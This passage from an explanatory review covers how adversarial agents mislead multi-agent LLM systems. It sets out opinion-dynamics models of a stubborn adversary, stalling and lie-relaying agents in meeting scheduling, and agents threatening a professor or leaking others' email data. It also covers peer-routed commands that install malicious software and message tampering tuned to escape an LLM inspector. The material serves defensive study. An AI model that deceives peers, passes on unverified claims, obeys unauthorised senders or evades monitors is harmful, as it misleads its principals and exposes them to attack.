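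This result concerns breaking a rule rather than accepting a wrong answer, and it comes from one model in a scenario tuned so that the model would start out undecided. Still, it fits the earlier results on numbers, since the agent was swayed by what its peers did but not by their arguments. In its own accounts of more than 400 violations, the agent never named a teammate as a reason.

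## How one agent's influence spreads through a network

The debate experiments mostly compare a group's first answers with its last. They show that one agent can persuade others, but not how a false view spreads from agent to agent or why the same adversary succeeds in one group and fails in another. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) addresses both questions with an equation sociologists use to describe how people influence each other.

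In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini compares the adversary to a neighbour who keeps telling everyone that you make noise at night. Whether the others come to believe it depends on how persistent and how well connected the neighbour is, and on how readily the others change their minds, and the equation has a term for each of these three factors.

The adversary in this work is a group member that defends a wrong answer in every round. It sends messages only through the normal channels and in its turn. It cannot rewrite another agent's instructions or change the topology, and it runs on a model no more capable than its peers'.

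### The update rule

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, treats an opinion as a number and a discussion as repeated averaging. For a question with two possible answers, let an agent's opinion b be the probability it gives to the wrong one. (With more answers, the same rule applies to the probability of each.) In every round, agent i combines three things into its next opinion:

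bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ·sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)·αᵢ·bᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ)·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·bⱼ(t)

- **s** is the agent's starting belief, which it held before hearing from anyone.
- **γ** is its stubbornness, a number from 0 to 1. It sets how strongly the starting belief pulls the agent back in every round.
- **α** is its resistance to peers, also from 0 to 1. Of the weight that stubbornness leaves over, α stays with the agent's current opinion and the rest goes to its peers.
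- **wᵢⱼ** is the trust weight, the share of agent i's attention to its peers that goes to agent j. An agent's trust weights add up to 1, and the weight is zero where no channel exists, so this is where the topology enters.

Resistance (α) makes an agent slower to change its mind, while stubbornness (γ) makes it keep returning to its first view, however often its peers move it. An agent with high α and no stubbornness therefore changes its mind slowly but has no tendency to change it back.

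If γ = 1/3 and α = 1/2, the starting belief, the current opinion and the peers' opinions each get a third of the weight. Suppose an agent with these weights starts out certain of the right answer (b = 0), and its only peer is an adversary that stays certain of the wrong one. The agent's opinion moves to 1/3 after one round, 4/9 after two and 13/27 after three, and it converges to 1/2.

The agents in the experiments exchange ordinary text and report how likely they think each answer is. They don't use the equation themselves, which the researchers fit to those reports afterwards.

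### Why one agent that never yields takes over an agreeable group

Suppose first that every honest agent is fully agreeable, meaning that γ = 0. Without an adversary, the group converges on a weighted average of its starting opinions, and an agent's position in the network affects its weight. In a star whose agents all have the same α, the hub's starting opinion makes up half of the final consensus and the other agents share the other half.

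If one agent, the adversary, is certain of the wrong answer and never changes its opinion, every honest agent it can reach, directly or through others, ends up with that opinion. Once opinions have settled, each honest agent's opinion equals the average of its peers' opinions, since nothing else influences it. Consider the honest agent whose opinion is furthest from the adversary's. None of its peers is further away, so its opinion can equal their average only if all of them are equally far away. The same applies to their peers, and so on along the channels until one of the peers is the adversary itself. The adversary's distance from its own opinion is zero, so the furthest agent's distance must also be zero.

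The argument holds however little the other agents trust the adversary, as long as at least one gives it some weight. Trust and topology affect only the speed of the takeover. After ten rounds with six agents, α = 1/2 and equal trust in every peer, an adversary at the hub of a star has moved the others 99.9% of the way to its view. In a fully connected network it has moved them 65% of the way, and as a leaf of a star it has moved the hub 45% and the other leaves 38%. A takeover that is certain in theory may therefore be far from complete when a short discussion ends.

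Agreeable groups can also reach a wrong conclusion with no adversary present. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how language models distort an opinion as it passes between them. Llama-4-Scout shifted every opinion downwards, while two GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions. When agents were not anchored to their starting beliefs, asymmetric distortions compounded until the group confidently agreed on a wrong value. Anchored groups of the same models stayed much closer to the correct value.

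### Susceptibility

If honest agents have some stubbornness, the adversary no longer wins outright, and the question becomes how far it moves them. Let P stand for the weighted average of an agent's peers. When the discussion has settled, the agent's next opinion equals its current one:

b = γs + (1 − γ)αb + (1 − γ)(1 − α)P

Collecting the terms in b on the left gives

(1 − α + γα)·b = γs + (1 − γ)(1 − α)P

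and dividing through gives

b = (1 − ψ)s + ψP, where ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

The number ψ is the agent's susceptibility, the weight its settled opinion gives to its peers rather than to its own starting belief. For γ = 1/3 and α = 1/2, ψ is (1/3) ÷ (2/3), or 0.5, which is why the agent in the earlier example stopped halfway.

Susceptibility (ψ) falls as stubbornness (γ) or resistance (α) rises, but resistance lowers it only when the agent has some stubbornness. If γ = 0, then ψ = 1 whatever the value of α. Instructing an agent to be slow to accept what peers say therefore only delays its takeover if it has no fixed belief to return to. With γ = 1/3, raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers ψ from 0.5 to 0.29.

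### The adversary's share of the final opinion

Abedini and colleagues measure the adversary's power by its share of the group's final opinion, averaged over all N agents. A share of 0.3 means the average gives 30% weight to the adversary's view and 70% to the honest agents' starting beliefs. In each formula below, the honest agents all have susceptibility ψ, and w is the trust weight they give the adversary.

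| Adversary's position | Share of the final opinion |
|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N |
| Fully connected network | 1/N + (N − 1)ψw / (N[1 − ψ(1 − w)]) |
| Leaf of a star | 1/N + ψw[1 + (N − 2)ψ] / (N[1 − ψ²(1 − w)]) |

The 1/N in each formula is the adversary's own opinion, which counts towards the average. The rest is its influence on the others.

If the adversary is the hub, each leaf hears only from the adversary, whose view therefore makes up ψ of every leaf's opinion. This share doesn't depend on how much the leaves trust the adversary, because they have no other agent to listen to.

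In a fully connected network, each honest agent hears both the adversary and other honest agents that the adversary has already influenced. If x is the adversary's share of an honest agent's opinion, then x = ψ[w + (1 − w)x], which gives x = ψw / [1 − ψ(1 − w)].

A leaf agent can influence the other leaves only through the hub. The hub discounts what the leaf says, and the other leaves then discount what the hub says, so ψ appears squared.

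If six agents have ψ = 0.5 and the honest ones trust all their peers equally, an honest agent with five peers gives the adversary w = 0.2.

| Adversary's position | Share of each honest agent's opinion | Share of the group's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Fully connected network | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.13 for the hub, 0.06 for the other leaves | 0.23 |

The order is the same for any group of three or more agents and any values of ψ and w between 0 and 1.

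### When the adversary dominates

The paper counts the group as taken over when the adversary's share exceeds one half. Setting each formula above 1/2 and solving gives three conditions:

- The hub dominates if ψ > (N − 2) / [2(N − 1)].
- An adversary in a fully connected network dominates if w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ).
- A leaf dominates if w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²) / [2ψ + (N − 2)ψ²].

With six agents and ψ = 0.5, an adversary at the hub dominates, because it only needs the honest agents' susceptibility ψ to exceed 0.4. A fully connected adversary would need a trust weight w above 0.67, more than three times an equal share. An adversary at a leaf would need a weight of 1.5, which is impossible. Even if the hub listened only to the leaf, the leaf's share of influence would be 0.42. At w = 0.2, the fully connected adversary would dominate if ψ exceeded 0.77, and the leaf would if ψ exceeded 0.87.

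Whether an agent changes its answer depends on its initial confidence as well as on ψ. The share formulas leave out confidence, so a share above one half does not necessarily mean that the group answers wrongly. In the hub example, the 0.58 includes the adversary's own opinion, and each honest leaf ends up exactly undecided if it began certain of the right answer. If it began only 70% sure, it finishes with 35% on the right answer and may well choose the wrong one.

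### How well the model fits real discussions

Abedini and colleagues tested the equation on six language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 3 14B. Groups of four to eight agents, one of them an adversary, discussed 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. Each discussion consisted of an initial answer followed by ten rounds of messages.

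When fitted to all ten rounds, the equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' beliefs, depending on the model and task. The mean squared error ranged from 0.0016 to 0.020, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 to 14 percentage points in the probability an agent assigns to an answer. The equation fitted Gemini 3 Flash best and Ministral, the smallest model, worst. When fitted only to rounds 0 to 7 and used to forecast rounds 8 to 10, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation.

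The forecast is an easier test than it looks. Opinions usually settle within ten rounds, so predicting no change after round 7 would often do well too. The last rounds also come from the same discussion as the first, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that parameters from one question would predict opinions on the next.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) sets the Friedkin-Johnsen equation a harder test by scoring it on how opinions change from each round to the next. Three agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms over five rounds, with no adversary. When fitted to a discussion, the equation accounted for 30% to 37% of the variation in that discussion's changes, but only 4% to 12% in a new discussion of the same case. The equation is therefore much better at describing where agents' opinions end up than at predicting each step.

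*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found more favourable results for most of the models it tested. Only Mistral Large clearly departed from the equation. The agents' openness to the discussion averaged above 80%, so their starting opinions carried a weight of less than 20%.

The results matched the theory's main prediction, which was the order of the three positions. Abedini and colleagues took questions that a group answers correctly when no adversary is present, and counted how many honest agents began with the right answer and finished with a wrong one. In groups of six, the average rate was 65% with the adversary at the hub, 33% in a fully connected network and 24% with the adversary at a leaf. These figures are close to the shares in the worked example by coincidence, since they measure something else and nobody chose ψ = 0.5 to match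 them. The rates varied greatly between models. When the honest agents were agreeable and unassertive, a hub adversary misled Gemini 3 Flash every time and MiniMax-M2.5 in 29% to 54% of cases.

### Where fixed weights and averages fail

One of the paper's examples is hard to explain with the equation. Six Gemini agents in a star network had to choose a tool for sending a text message. The adversary, a leaf, argued for a pet-food service, claiming that the obviously named tool was a decoy. After one exchange, the hub raised the probability it gave the pet-food service from 0.1 to 0.8. By the second round every agent favoured the wrong tool, and the group stayed wrong until the end. If the four honest leaves started out about as doubtful as the hub, averaging can produce the hub's jump only if the hub gave the adversary nearly 80% of the weight. Fitting the equation to the results can yield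 such a weight, but nothing about the network would have suggested it beforehand.

In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), two political groups of agents arguing about nuclear energy also moved abruptly towards neutrality, whereas the Friedkin-Johnsen model produced a gradual shift.

The theory also fails to account for majorities. It predicts that more agreeable agents are easier to mislead, and they were when the adversary was at the hub. In fully connected networks, however, two models showed the opposite pattern. The adversary misled about 3% of GPT-5 mini agents prompted to be highly agreeable and 16% of moderately agreeable ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5% and 14%. (The paper's table labels the trait stubbornness, but its values make sense only as agreeableness.) A likely reason is that an agreeable agent with four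 honest peers and one dishonest one sides with the majority. Under the theory's equation, the adversary's fifth of the attention would add up over successive rounds and win over most of the group within ten.

An average also cannot fall outside the range of the opinions that go into it. If three agents begin between 40% and 60% sure of an answer, the equation never takes any of them to 90%. Pokharel and Dantu found that in 77% of discussions among Llama-3.1-70B agents, an agent's confidence in the correct diagnosis rose more than ten percentage points above anyone's starting confidence. In one case it went from 60% to 93%. The same happened in about a quarter of discussions among agents running Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b.

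Pokharel and Dantu address this by allowing each agent to have a hidden anchor, an unstated belief that keeps influencing it. The equation is the same, but s is now an unknown to estimate instead of the agent's first answer. For Llama, this version explained 44% of the variation in new discussions, compared with about 5% for the original. It made no real difference for Qwen and made the predictions for gpt-oss much worse. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result rests on one model and that they inferred the anchor from behaviour without finding it inside the network.

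*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for a similar pull. The researchers assigned 30 agents opinions on climate change, vaccines or gun control, from strongly opposed to strongly in favour, and let them exchange posts. The assigned opinion had almost no lasting effect, with a weight of at most 0.04, and the Friedkin-Johnsen model fitted no better than plain averaging. Adding a term for a pull towards one opinion, shared by all agents on the same language model, cut the error in the predicted group average by up to 88%. The researchers caution that this term may also capture effects of the prompts and of how they scored opinions.

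These results may be compatible with the good fit that Abedini and colleagues report. On an exam question, an agent's first answer is the model's own opinion, so a pull towards that answer is also a pull towards the opinion. An agent told to hold a particular view is pulled towards both that view and the one from the model's training, and the pull from training seems to be stronger. If so, an adversary would find it much harder to spread a false view that goes against the model's training than one the model already leans towards.

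### Comparing topologies in NetSafe

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more topologies than Abedini and colleagues did, but without a theory to predict the results. Six agents running on GPT-4o mini, one of them an adversary, discussed each question for ten rounds. The questions comprised 153 true-or-false facts, 127 commonsense questions and 113 maths problems. The table shows the drop in the honest agents' final accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same network without an adversary.

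The last column applies the Friedkin-Johnsen equation to the same networks, a calculation Yu and colleagues did not do. It gives the share of an honest agent's opinion that comes from the adversary, on average, if ψ = 0.5 and every agent trusts its neighbours equally.

| Topology and adversary's place | Facts | Commonsense | Maths | Share in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, at one end | 9.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 7% |
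| Cycle | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 15% |
| Binary tree, at the root | 17.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 17% |
| Fully connected | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 17% |
| Star, at the centre | 26.1 | 13.1 | 4.6 | 25% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that better-connected networks are more vulnerable, but the results only partly support this. The chain did best on facts and commonsense, as their conclusion implies, but the fully connected network, which has the most channels, did only about as badly as the cycle and the tree. The equation matches the order of the results better. Vulnerability depends on how many agents hear the adversary directly and how many honest agents each of them also hears. In the fully connected network, every agent hears the adversary but also hears four honest peers.

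The star in this study differs from the one in the theory. Yu and colleagues report how efficiently information travels through each network, and their figure for the star is higher than a pure star would have and matches a hub whose five outer agents are also linked in a ring. The ring gives each outer agent two honest neighbours, which is why the model's share is 25% here and not 50%. It may also help explain why the adversary's position made little difference. On commonsense questions, accuracy was 53.5% with the adversary at the centre and 55.5% with it on the outside, where the ring gave it three direct listeners instead of one.

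The maths column shows no clear effect of topology. The variance that Yu and colleagues report over three runs implies a standard deviation of about three points, so differences this small could be chance. The overall effect was also smaller for maths than for facts, perhaps because an agent has firmer grounds for its answer when it works through a calculation than when it recalls a fact.

The content of the false view mattered even more. When the adversary defended stereotypes instead of factual errors, the honest agents identified the stereotypes as biased at least 99.8% of the time in all five networks. The agents and channels were the same, so a fixed susceptibility ψ cannot explain the difference. At best, ψ describes how a particular model treats a particular kind of claim.

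Adding a second adversary did the most damage where agents had many channels. It lowered accuracy on facts from 80% to 59% in the fully connected network, but only from 84% to 81% in the chain. Results with other models suggest that the choice of model can matter more than topology. With Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy on facts fell to 29% in the chain and 9% in the star. These models date from 2024, but the hub's advantage persisted in the newer models that Abedini and colleagues tested.

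### Three levers and what they cost

A designer can change three quantities in the share formulas: the number of honest agents, their susceptibility, and the trust they place in the adversary. The table shows how each change affects the adversary's share in the worked example.

| Change | Hub | Fully connected | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (six agents, ψ = 0.5, w = 0.2) | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
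| Ten honest agents instead of five, all peers equally trusted | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Stubbornness γ raised from 1/3 to 1/2 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Trust in the adversary halved to 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Adding honest agents dilutes the adversary's influence but requires more computation. Every new agent has to read and write messages in every round, and in a fully connected network the number of channels grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. The benefit also depends on agents spreading their trust evenly. An adversary persuasive enough to keep 20% of everyone's attention has the same influence on each honest agent however large the group becomes. If the adversary is the hub of a star network, extra agents hardly help, because each new one hears only the adversary.

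Experiments give mixed evidence on whether adding agents weakens an adversary. Abedini and colleagues found that going from four agents to eight generally reduced the adversary's success, with the smallest reduction when the adversary was the hub. In NetSafe's star network, factual accuracy fell from 75% with seven honest agents to 71% with nine, though a drop this small could be due to chance.

Of the three changes, only lower susceptibility brings the hub's share below one half. Designers can try to lower it by telling agents to hold to their instructions, by tying them to a verified database, or by having them examine a peer's claim before accepting it. However, this also makes the agents harder to correct. At ψ = 0.5, an honest hub with the right answer moves a mistaken leaf halfway towards that answer. At ψ = 1/3, the value that results from the extra stubbornness, it moves the leaf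 only a third of the way. A stubborn group may never agree, and an honest but incompetent member that won't change its answer distorts the result just as an adversary would.

Prompts are also an unreliable way to set the parameter. Ministral remained highly vulnerable whatever character the researchers assigned it, possibly because such a small model struggles to stay in character. For several other models, making the honest agents more persuasive produced the most consistent gains, but it also increases their influence on one another.

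Reducing trust in the adversary still lets honest agents learn from each other, but it requires knowing which agent to distrust. Abedini and colleagues' trust-adaptive defence estimates which agents are trustworthy using questions whose answers the system's owner already knows, and many real tasks have no such questions. In a pure star network, where the leaves hear only from the hub, lowering trust cannot weaken an adversary at the hub unless the designer also gives the leaves another channel.

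## False facts, unauthorised requests and altered messages

An agent debating an exam question can work out the answer itself and argue back, but many ordinary messages are harder to check. An assistant that schedules meetings cannot see other people's calendars, so it relies on what their agents tell it. An agent asked to run a command may not know whether the sender is authorised to request it. Even when the sender is honest, an attacker who controls the channel can change the message before it arrives.

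### Scheduling with a dishonest agent

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange meetings for a fictional professor. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents, and each managed the calendar of the person it represented. In one scenario, students each asked the professor for a half-hour meeting. In the other, the professor organised a staff meeting with teaching assistants who had few free slots in common.

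In one configuration, every agent ran on GPT-5.4. In the other, one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest on GPT-5.4. The instructions explained the goal, the calendar and the messaging tools but set no rules for how the agents should talk to each other. Each condition had ten runs, so each run accounts for ten percentage points of a result.

To test stalling, the researchers replaced one honest agent in the staff meeting with one that answered promptly but always gave an excuse for why its principal could not attend. The other agents could not check the excuses. The table shows how often the agents booked the meeting with and without the stalling agent.

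| Channel and number of assistants | GPT-5.4 only, all honest | GPT-5.4 only, one staller | Mixed models, all honest | Mixed models, one staller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one messages, 3 | 70% | 20% | 100% | 40% |
| One-to-one messages, 5 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Group channel, 3 | 90% | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| Group channel, 5 | 60% | 10% | 80% | 50% |

With seven assistants, the rate with a staller ranged from 0% to 60%. The honest columns matter because scheduling often failed even without an adversary. In the second row, for example, the GPT-5.4 agents did no worse with a staller than without one.

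The stalling agent did not need a convincing lie, because nobody had told the professor's agent how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. In the GPT-5.4 configuration, the professor's agent often booked the meeting with the assistants who were free, then cancelled it when the stalling agent objected. In the mixed configuration, it often left the meeting unbooked and waited for the professor to decide. Some principals would want their agent to wait, so the booking rate probably overstates the harm in the mixed configuration.

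Social pressure worked less often. An agent acting for one of two students pressed the professor's agent to drop an existing commitment. In some runs it threatened to report the professor for discrimination, and in others it asked for special consideration. It succeeded in three of ten runs when all the agents used GPT-5.4 and in one of ten when they used a mix of models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

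### A principal's lie, passed on as fact

In the study's most effective attack, one agent falsely told another that its existing commitment had been cancelled, which appeared to free the slot for a meeting the first agent wanted. The models refused when the researchers asked them directly to lie, but the first agent passed on the false cancellation when its principal stated it as a fact.

This is the relayed lie from the earlier comparison of definitions. Training an agent to be honest does not prevent it, because the agent has no reason to think it is saying anything false. A test that checks only whether a model will lie on request would therefore miss the problem.

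In the GPT-5.4 configuration, the target gave up its commitment in all ten runs, whether it acted for the student or the professor. In the mixed configuration, the attack worked in three of ten runs against the student's agent and two of ten against the professor's. Some targets noted that nobody had confirmed the cancellation but changed the calendar anyway. In one failed attack, the professor's agent asked for verification and offered another time.

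Ten runs are enough to rule out chance as the cause of the gap between configurations. The 95% confidence interval is 69% to 100% for ten successes out of ten and 7% to 65% for three out of ten. However, the researchers refined the attack on the GPT-5.4 configuration and then reused it on the mixed one, where they expect further refinement would also raise the success rate. The lower figures therefore measure how well an attack transfers to a different configuration, and may be a poor guide to how well Claude Opus 4.8 would resist an attack designed for it.

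A target could check a cancellation by asking whoever organised the other commitment, but it must first know who may cancel what to recognise that it should ask. For example, a course instructor's agent can reasonably announce a new deadline to students, but a student's agent cannot announce one to the instructor. Chugh and colleagues doubt that better models alone will solve this, because who may do what depends on the relationships in each deployment. They propose a layered "social harness" to manage an agent's dealings with others.

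### Requests routed through an acquaintance

Chugh and colleagues also tested whether an agent could hide who was behind a request. A student's agent asked a mutual acquaintance's agent to host a gathering and invite a particular person without mentioning the student. A stalker could use this to reach someone who would refuse a direct invitation. The target received an invitation in one of ten runs when all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, and in two of ten when the acquaintance's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The GPT-5.4 intermediary kept the student's role secret in its one successful run, while the Opus intermediary revealed it to the target both times.

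Most attempts failed earlier, because the student's agent refused to send the request or the acquaintance's agent never invited the target. The rates are low, but a stalker can try more than once, and one success could lead to a death.

In a second test, five students' agents each asked the professor's agent about a different weekday and then combined the answers. They reconstructed the whole week's calendar in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the configuration. The professor's agent disclosed availability and named the calendar events in every run, so the failures came from mistakes in reporting and copying. No request needed to contain a false statement. Each was plausible alone, and only someone who could see all five conversations would have had reason to object.

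### Commands from a user, a document and a peer

An agent may trust a request simply because it comes from another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared three routes by which a command to install malicious software could reach an agent: a direct prompt, a document the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question, and a second agent that had read such a document. They tested 18 models, most of them from 2025, on isolated machines.

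The researchers wrote six versions of the attack and tried each up to three times per model. They called a model vulnerable if any attempt worked. The first column of results below uses this measure. The second is a count from their detailed results, which list the outcome for each of the 108 combinations of model and attack version.

| Route | Models that failed at least once | Combinations that failed |
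|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 94% | 74% |
| Retrieved document | 83% | 58% |
| Request from a peer | 100% | 81% |

The first measure moves the results for every route towards 100%, because a model that gives in to one attempt in ten has an 85% chance of failing at least once in 18 attempts. An earlier version of the paper, with 17 models, reported 41%, 53% and 82% for the same routes, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the testing procedure.

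The results also varied widely between models. The peer's request worked with more versions of the attack than the direct prompt on six models, fewer on five and the same number on seven. Some of the most cautious models changed most. Llama 4 refused all six versions when they came directly or in a document but carried out four of them for a peer. Claude Opus 4 carried out two versions when prompted directly and five when a peer asked.

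### Whether agents trust peers more than people

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people, but their results could have simpler explanations. The direct prompts and poisoned documents surrounded the command with pressure and urgency, which a model could recognise as signs of an attack. The calling agent passed on the command without either. The receiving agent had also been instructed that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so a request from another agent looked like its normal work.

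A follow-up with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also suggests that trust doesn't fully explain the attack's success. The researchers replaced the agents' general command tool with one meant only for testing network connections. The attack still worked through direct prompts and documents, but it failed on all three models when a peer made the request. The target took the network address it needed from the peer's message and left out the malicious part. When the researchers supplied a more flexible tool, the peer's request worked on all three again. Trust in the peer presumably stayed the same throughout, but the change of tools altered what the target could do with the request.

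Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a cleaner test on 12 open-weight models by keeping the message fixed and changing only the label on its sender. Each model answered questions after reading the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models gave up their own answer for the peers' answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The difference between the human and unlabelled conditions was not significant.

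AI peers therefore had slightly more influence, but this may not be because they were AI. When the researchers assigned the model to an arbitrary "blue" group, it followed a wrong blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong green majority 4.2% of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and the average effect of belonging to the same group was no longer significant. Following a wrong answer differs from carrying out a harmful command, so these figures don't show what happened with Llama 4. Still, a preference of a few percentage points is unlikely to explain a jump from no successful attacks to four out of six.

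Agents also obey people who have no authority over them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers who did not own an agent asked it for other people's email details, claiming to be short of time. It returned a file with 124 records, most of them unrelated to the person asking. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared instructions hidden in the text of records with instructions from a person or agent who had no authority to change the task. Across 16 models, agents followed the unauthorised person or agent in 46.2% of the runs where they saw the instruction, and the hidden text in 19.5%. They rarely treated the unauthorised instruction as a conflict with the user's goal.

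An agent's status within a team can also affect how much other agents trust it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examined orchestrators that could see labels naming the model each subordinate agent ran on. The orchestrators acted on a risky response in 72.0% of cases on average, even when another subordinate contradicted it. Hiding the labels was the most consistent defence, whereas confirming that they were genuine made the risky agent more credible.

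Together, these results suggest that a request succeeds mainly because it looks like part of the job, and that a peer is only one of several senders who can make it look that way. Separating the possible causes requires experiments that vary the sender or the claim of authority and hold everything else constant. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) varies the route a request takes while keeping the visible claim, the available actions and the tool permissions the same. It also compares an unsigned claim with one that asserts authority without evidence and one that identifies its source but carries no authorisation.

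An attack can also mislead its target without causing an unsafe action. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested a team in which a compromised agent with few permissions could influence one with more. In one condition, the attack corrupted the request validator's judgement every time, but a separate authorisation check blocked every unsafe action. An experiment that recorded only the actions would have missed the corrupted judgement.

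### Changing a message on its way

Honest agents can mislead each other if someone alters their messages in transit. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker can intercept and manipulate the messages that one target agent receives, but cannot tamper with any other agent, channel or tool. The attacker knows the team's task but not how its agents are connected or which models they use.

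The attack repeats four steps:

1. An adversarial agent outside the team intercepts the messages meant for the target.
2. It judges how far its previous instructions have advanced its goal.
3. It writes new instructions that suit the target's role and sends them to the target.
4. The target acts on them and sends its own reply to the rest of the team.

The attack therefore combines two faults. The target suffers a prompt injection and then sends misleading messages to the other agents, even though nobody has reprogrammed it.

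In tests by He and colleagues, the attacker tried either to make the team refuse its task or to change the output in a specified way. The change was either to shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer or to add to a program a function that scanned the user's files under the pretence of a safety check. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieved its goal, for teams built with AutoGen, a common framework for multi-agent systems.

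| Goal and task | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, biology | 93% | 41% | 44% | 52% |
| Changed answer, physics | 88% | 45% | 51% | 41% |
| Added function, programming | 95% | 90% | 96% | 83% |
| Refusal, biology | 96% | 94% | 95% | 89% |
| Refusal, physics | 90% | 80% | 89% | 71% |

The chain did worst when the attacker tried to change an answer, although it was the safest network for facts and commonsense questions in NetSafe's persuasion test. The results differ because of the target's position and how the team produces its answer. NetSafe placed its adversary at one end of a six-agent chain and measured the accuracy of all the honest agents. In the attack on the answer, the target was the second of three agents, and the third gave the final answer after reading only what the second sent. In the tree and the fully connected team, other agents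 could object before the team settled on an answer.

Topology mattered much less for the added function. The function did not interfere with the program's main purpose, so other agents had little reason to remove it. The changed answer was easy to spot. The attacker moved each letter four places along the alphabet, from B to F for example, so every answer to a four-option question became an option that does not exist. Checking that the final answer is one of the four options would catch every such change, so the 41% to 93% success rates reflect the agents' lack of scrutiny more than the difficulty of defence.

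Speaking order had as large an effect as topology. In the fully connected team, the attacker changed 44% of biology answers when it targeted the second speaker and 95% when it targeted the third, who spoke last. In the tree, targeting one of the two top agents instead of a lower one raised the rate from 41% to 67%. More persuasive instructions also raised the attacker's success rate, which on the same questions in the fully connected team was 14% with the least persuasive of three prompts and 44% with the most persuasive.

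He and colleagues then attacked two systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, where agents pass work down a chain without any monitoring or correction, the attack added the function in 76% to 100% of trials, whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the chief executive or chief product officer agent, but it worked in 45% to 56% of trials through the chief technology officer and 60% to 69% through the programmer. The researchers attribute ChatDev's resistance to its rules, which fix the goal and expected output of each phase. The two executives that never passed on the attack also take no part in the coding phase, so an instruction about code from them has to be passed along further.

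### Tampering over several rounds

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies an attack that is harder to notice than an agent suddenly demanding a refusal or an impossible answer. The attacker makes small changes to messages over several rounds and sometimes leaves a message alone to avoid attention. The researchers trained a small language model to plan these changes and required each altered message to stay close to the original in meaning and wording.

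They also had a language model inspect the traffic for messages that did not fit the sender or the task, or that looked malicious. The table averages their results over six tasks. A higher stealth score means the inspector flagged fewer messages. The last column shows results for the attack by Amayuelas and colleagues, in which an adversary inside the team argues for a wrong answer.

| Topology | Gradual tampering: success | Gradual tampering: stealth | Agent-in-the-Middle, changed output: success | Agent-in-the-Middle, changed output: stealth | Arguing adversary: success |
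|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 80% | 73% | 67% | 38% | 39% |
| Chain | 83% | 74% | 74% | 35% | 46% |
| Hierarchical | 85% | 74% | 61% | 35% | 31% |

The hierarchy gave the best protection against the two older attacks and none against gradual tampering. Yan and colleagues suggest that a deep hierarchy weakens a fixed attack by spreading messages out, but that an attacker that plans each round can adapt to the hierarchy. However, results for their own attack differ little between topologies, and changing the topology alone seems unlikely to stop it.

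Part of the improvement over Agent-in-the-Middle comes from the way the researchers compared the attacks. Their attacker chooses its own goal for each task, so it can pick one it is likely to reach, while Agent-in-the-Middle has to produce a fixed change. They also averaged the older attack's results over its three levels of persuasiveness, including the two weaker ones. Training also accounts for much of the attack's power. Without it, the success rate fell to between 32% and 36% across three groups of tasks. GPT-4o, used as the attacker without special training, succeeded 51% to 64% of the time.

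The stealth scores are also less alarming when an attacker has to alter several messages. If a score of 74% means that the inspector flags about a quarter of altered messages, an attacker who alters four would go unflagged only 30% of the time. Success and stealth are measured separately, so the 85% success rate includes attacks that a system might have stopped after the first flag.

Both tampering studies assume that the attacker already controls a channel. As Yan and colleagues point out, most current frameworks pass messages inside a program or between programs on the same system. An attacker who can intercept these messages has usually broken into the computer and has easier ways to do damage. The threat is more realistic when agents run on different servers and exchange messages without checking that they arrive unchanged.

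### One bot calling another in a Google repository

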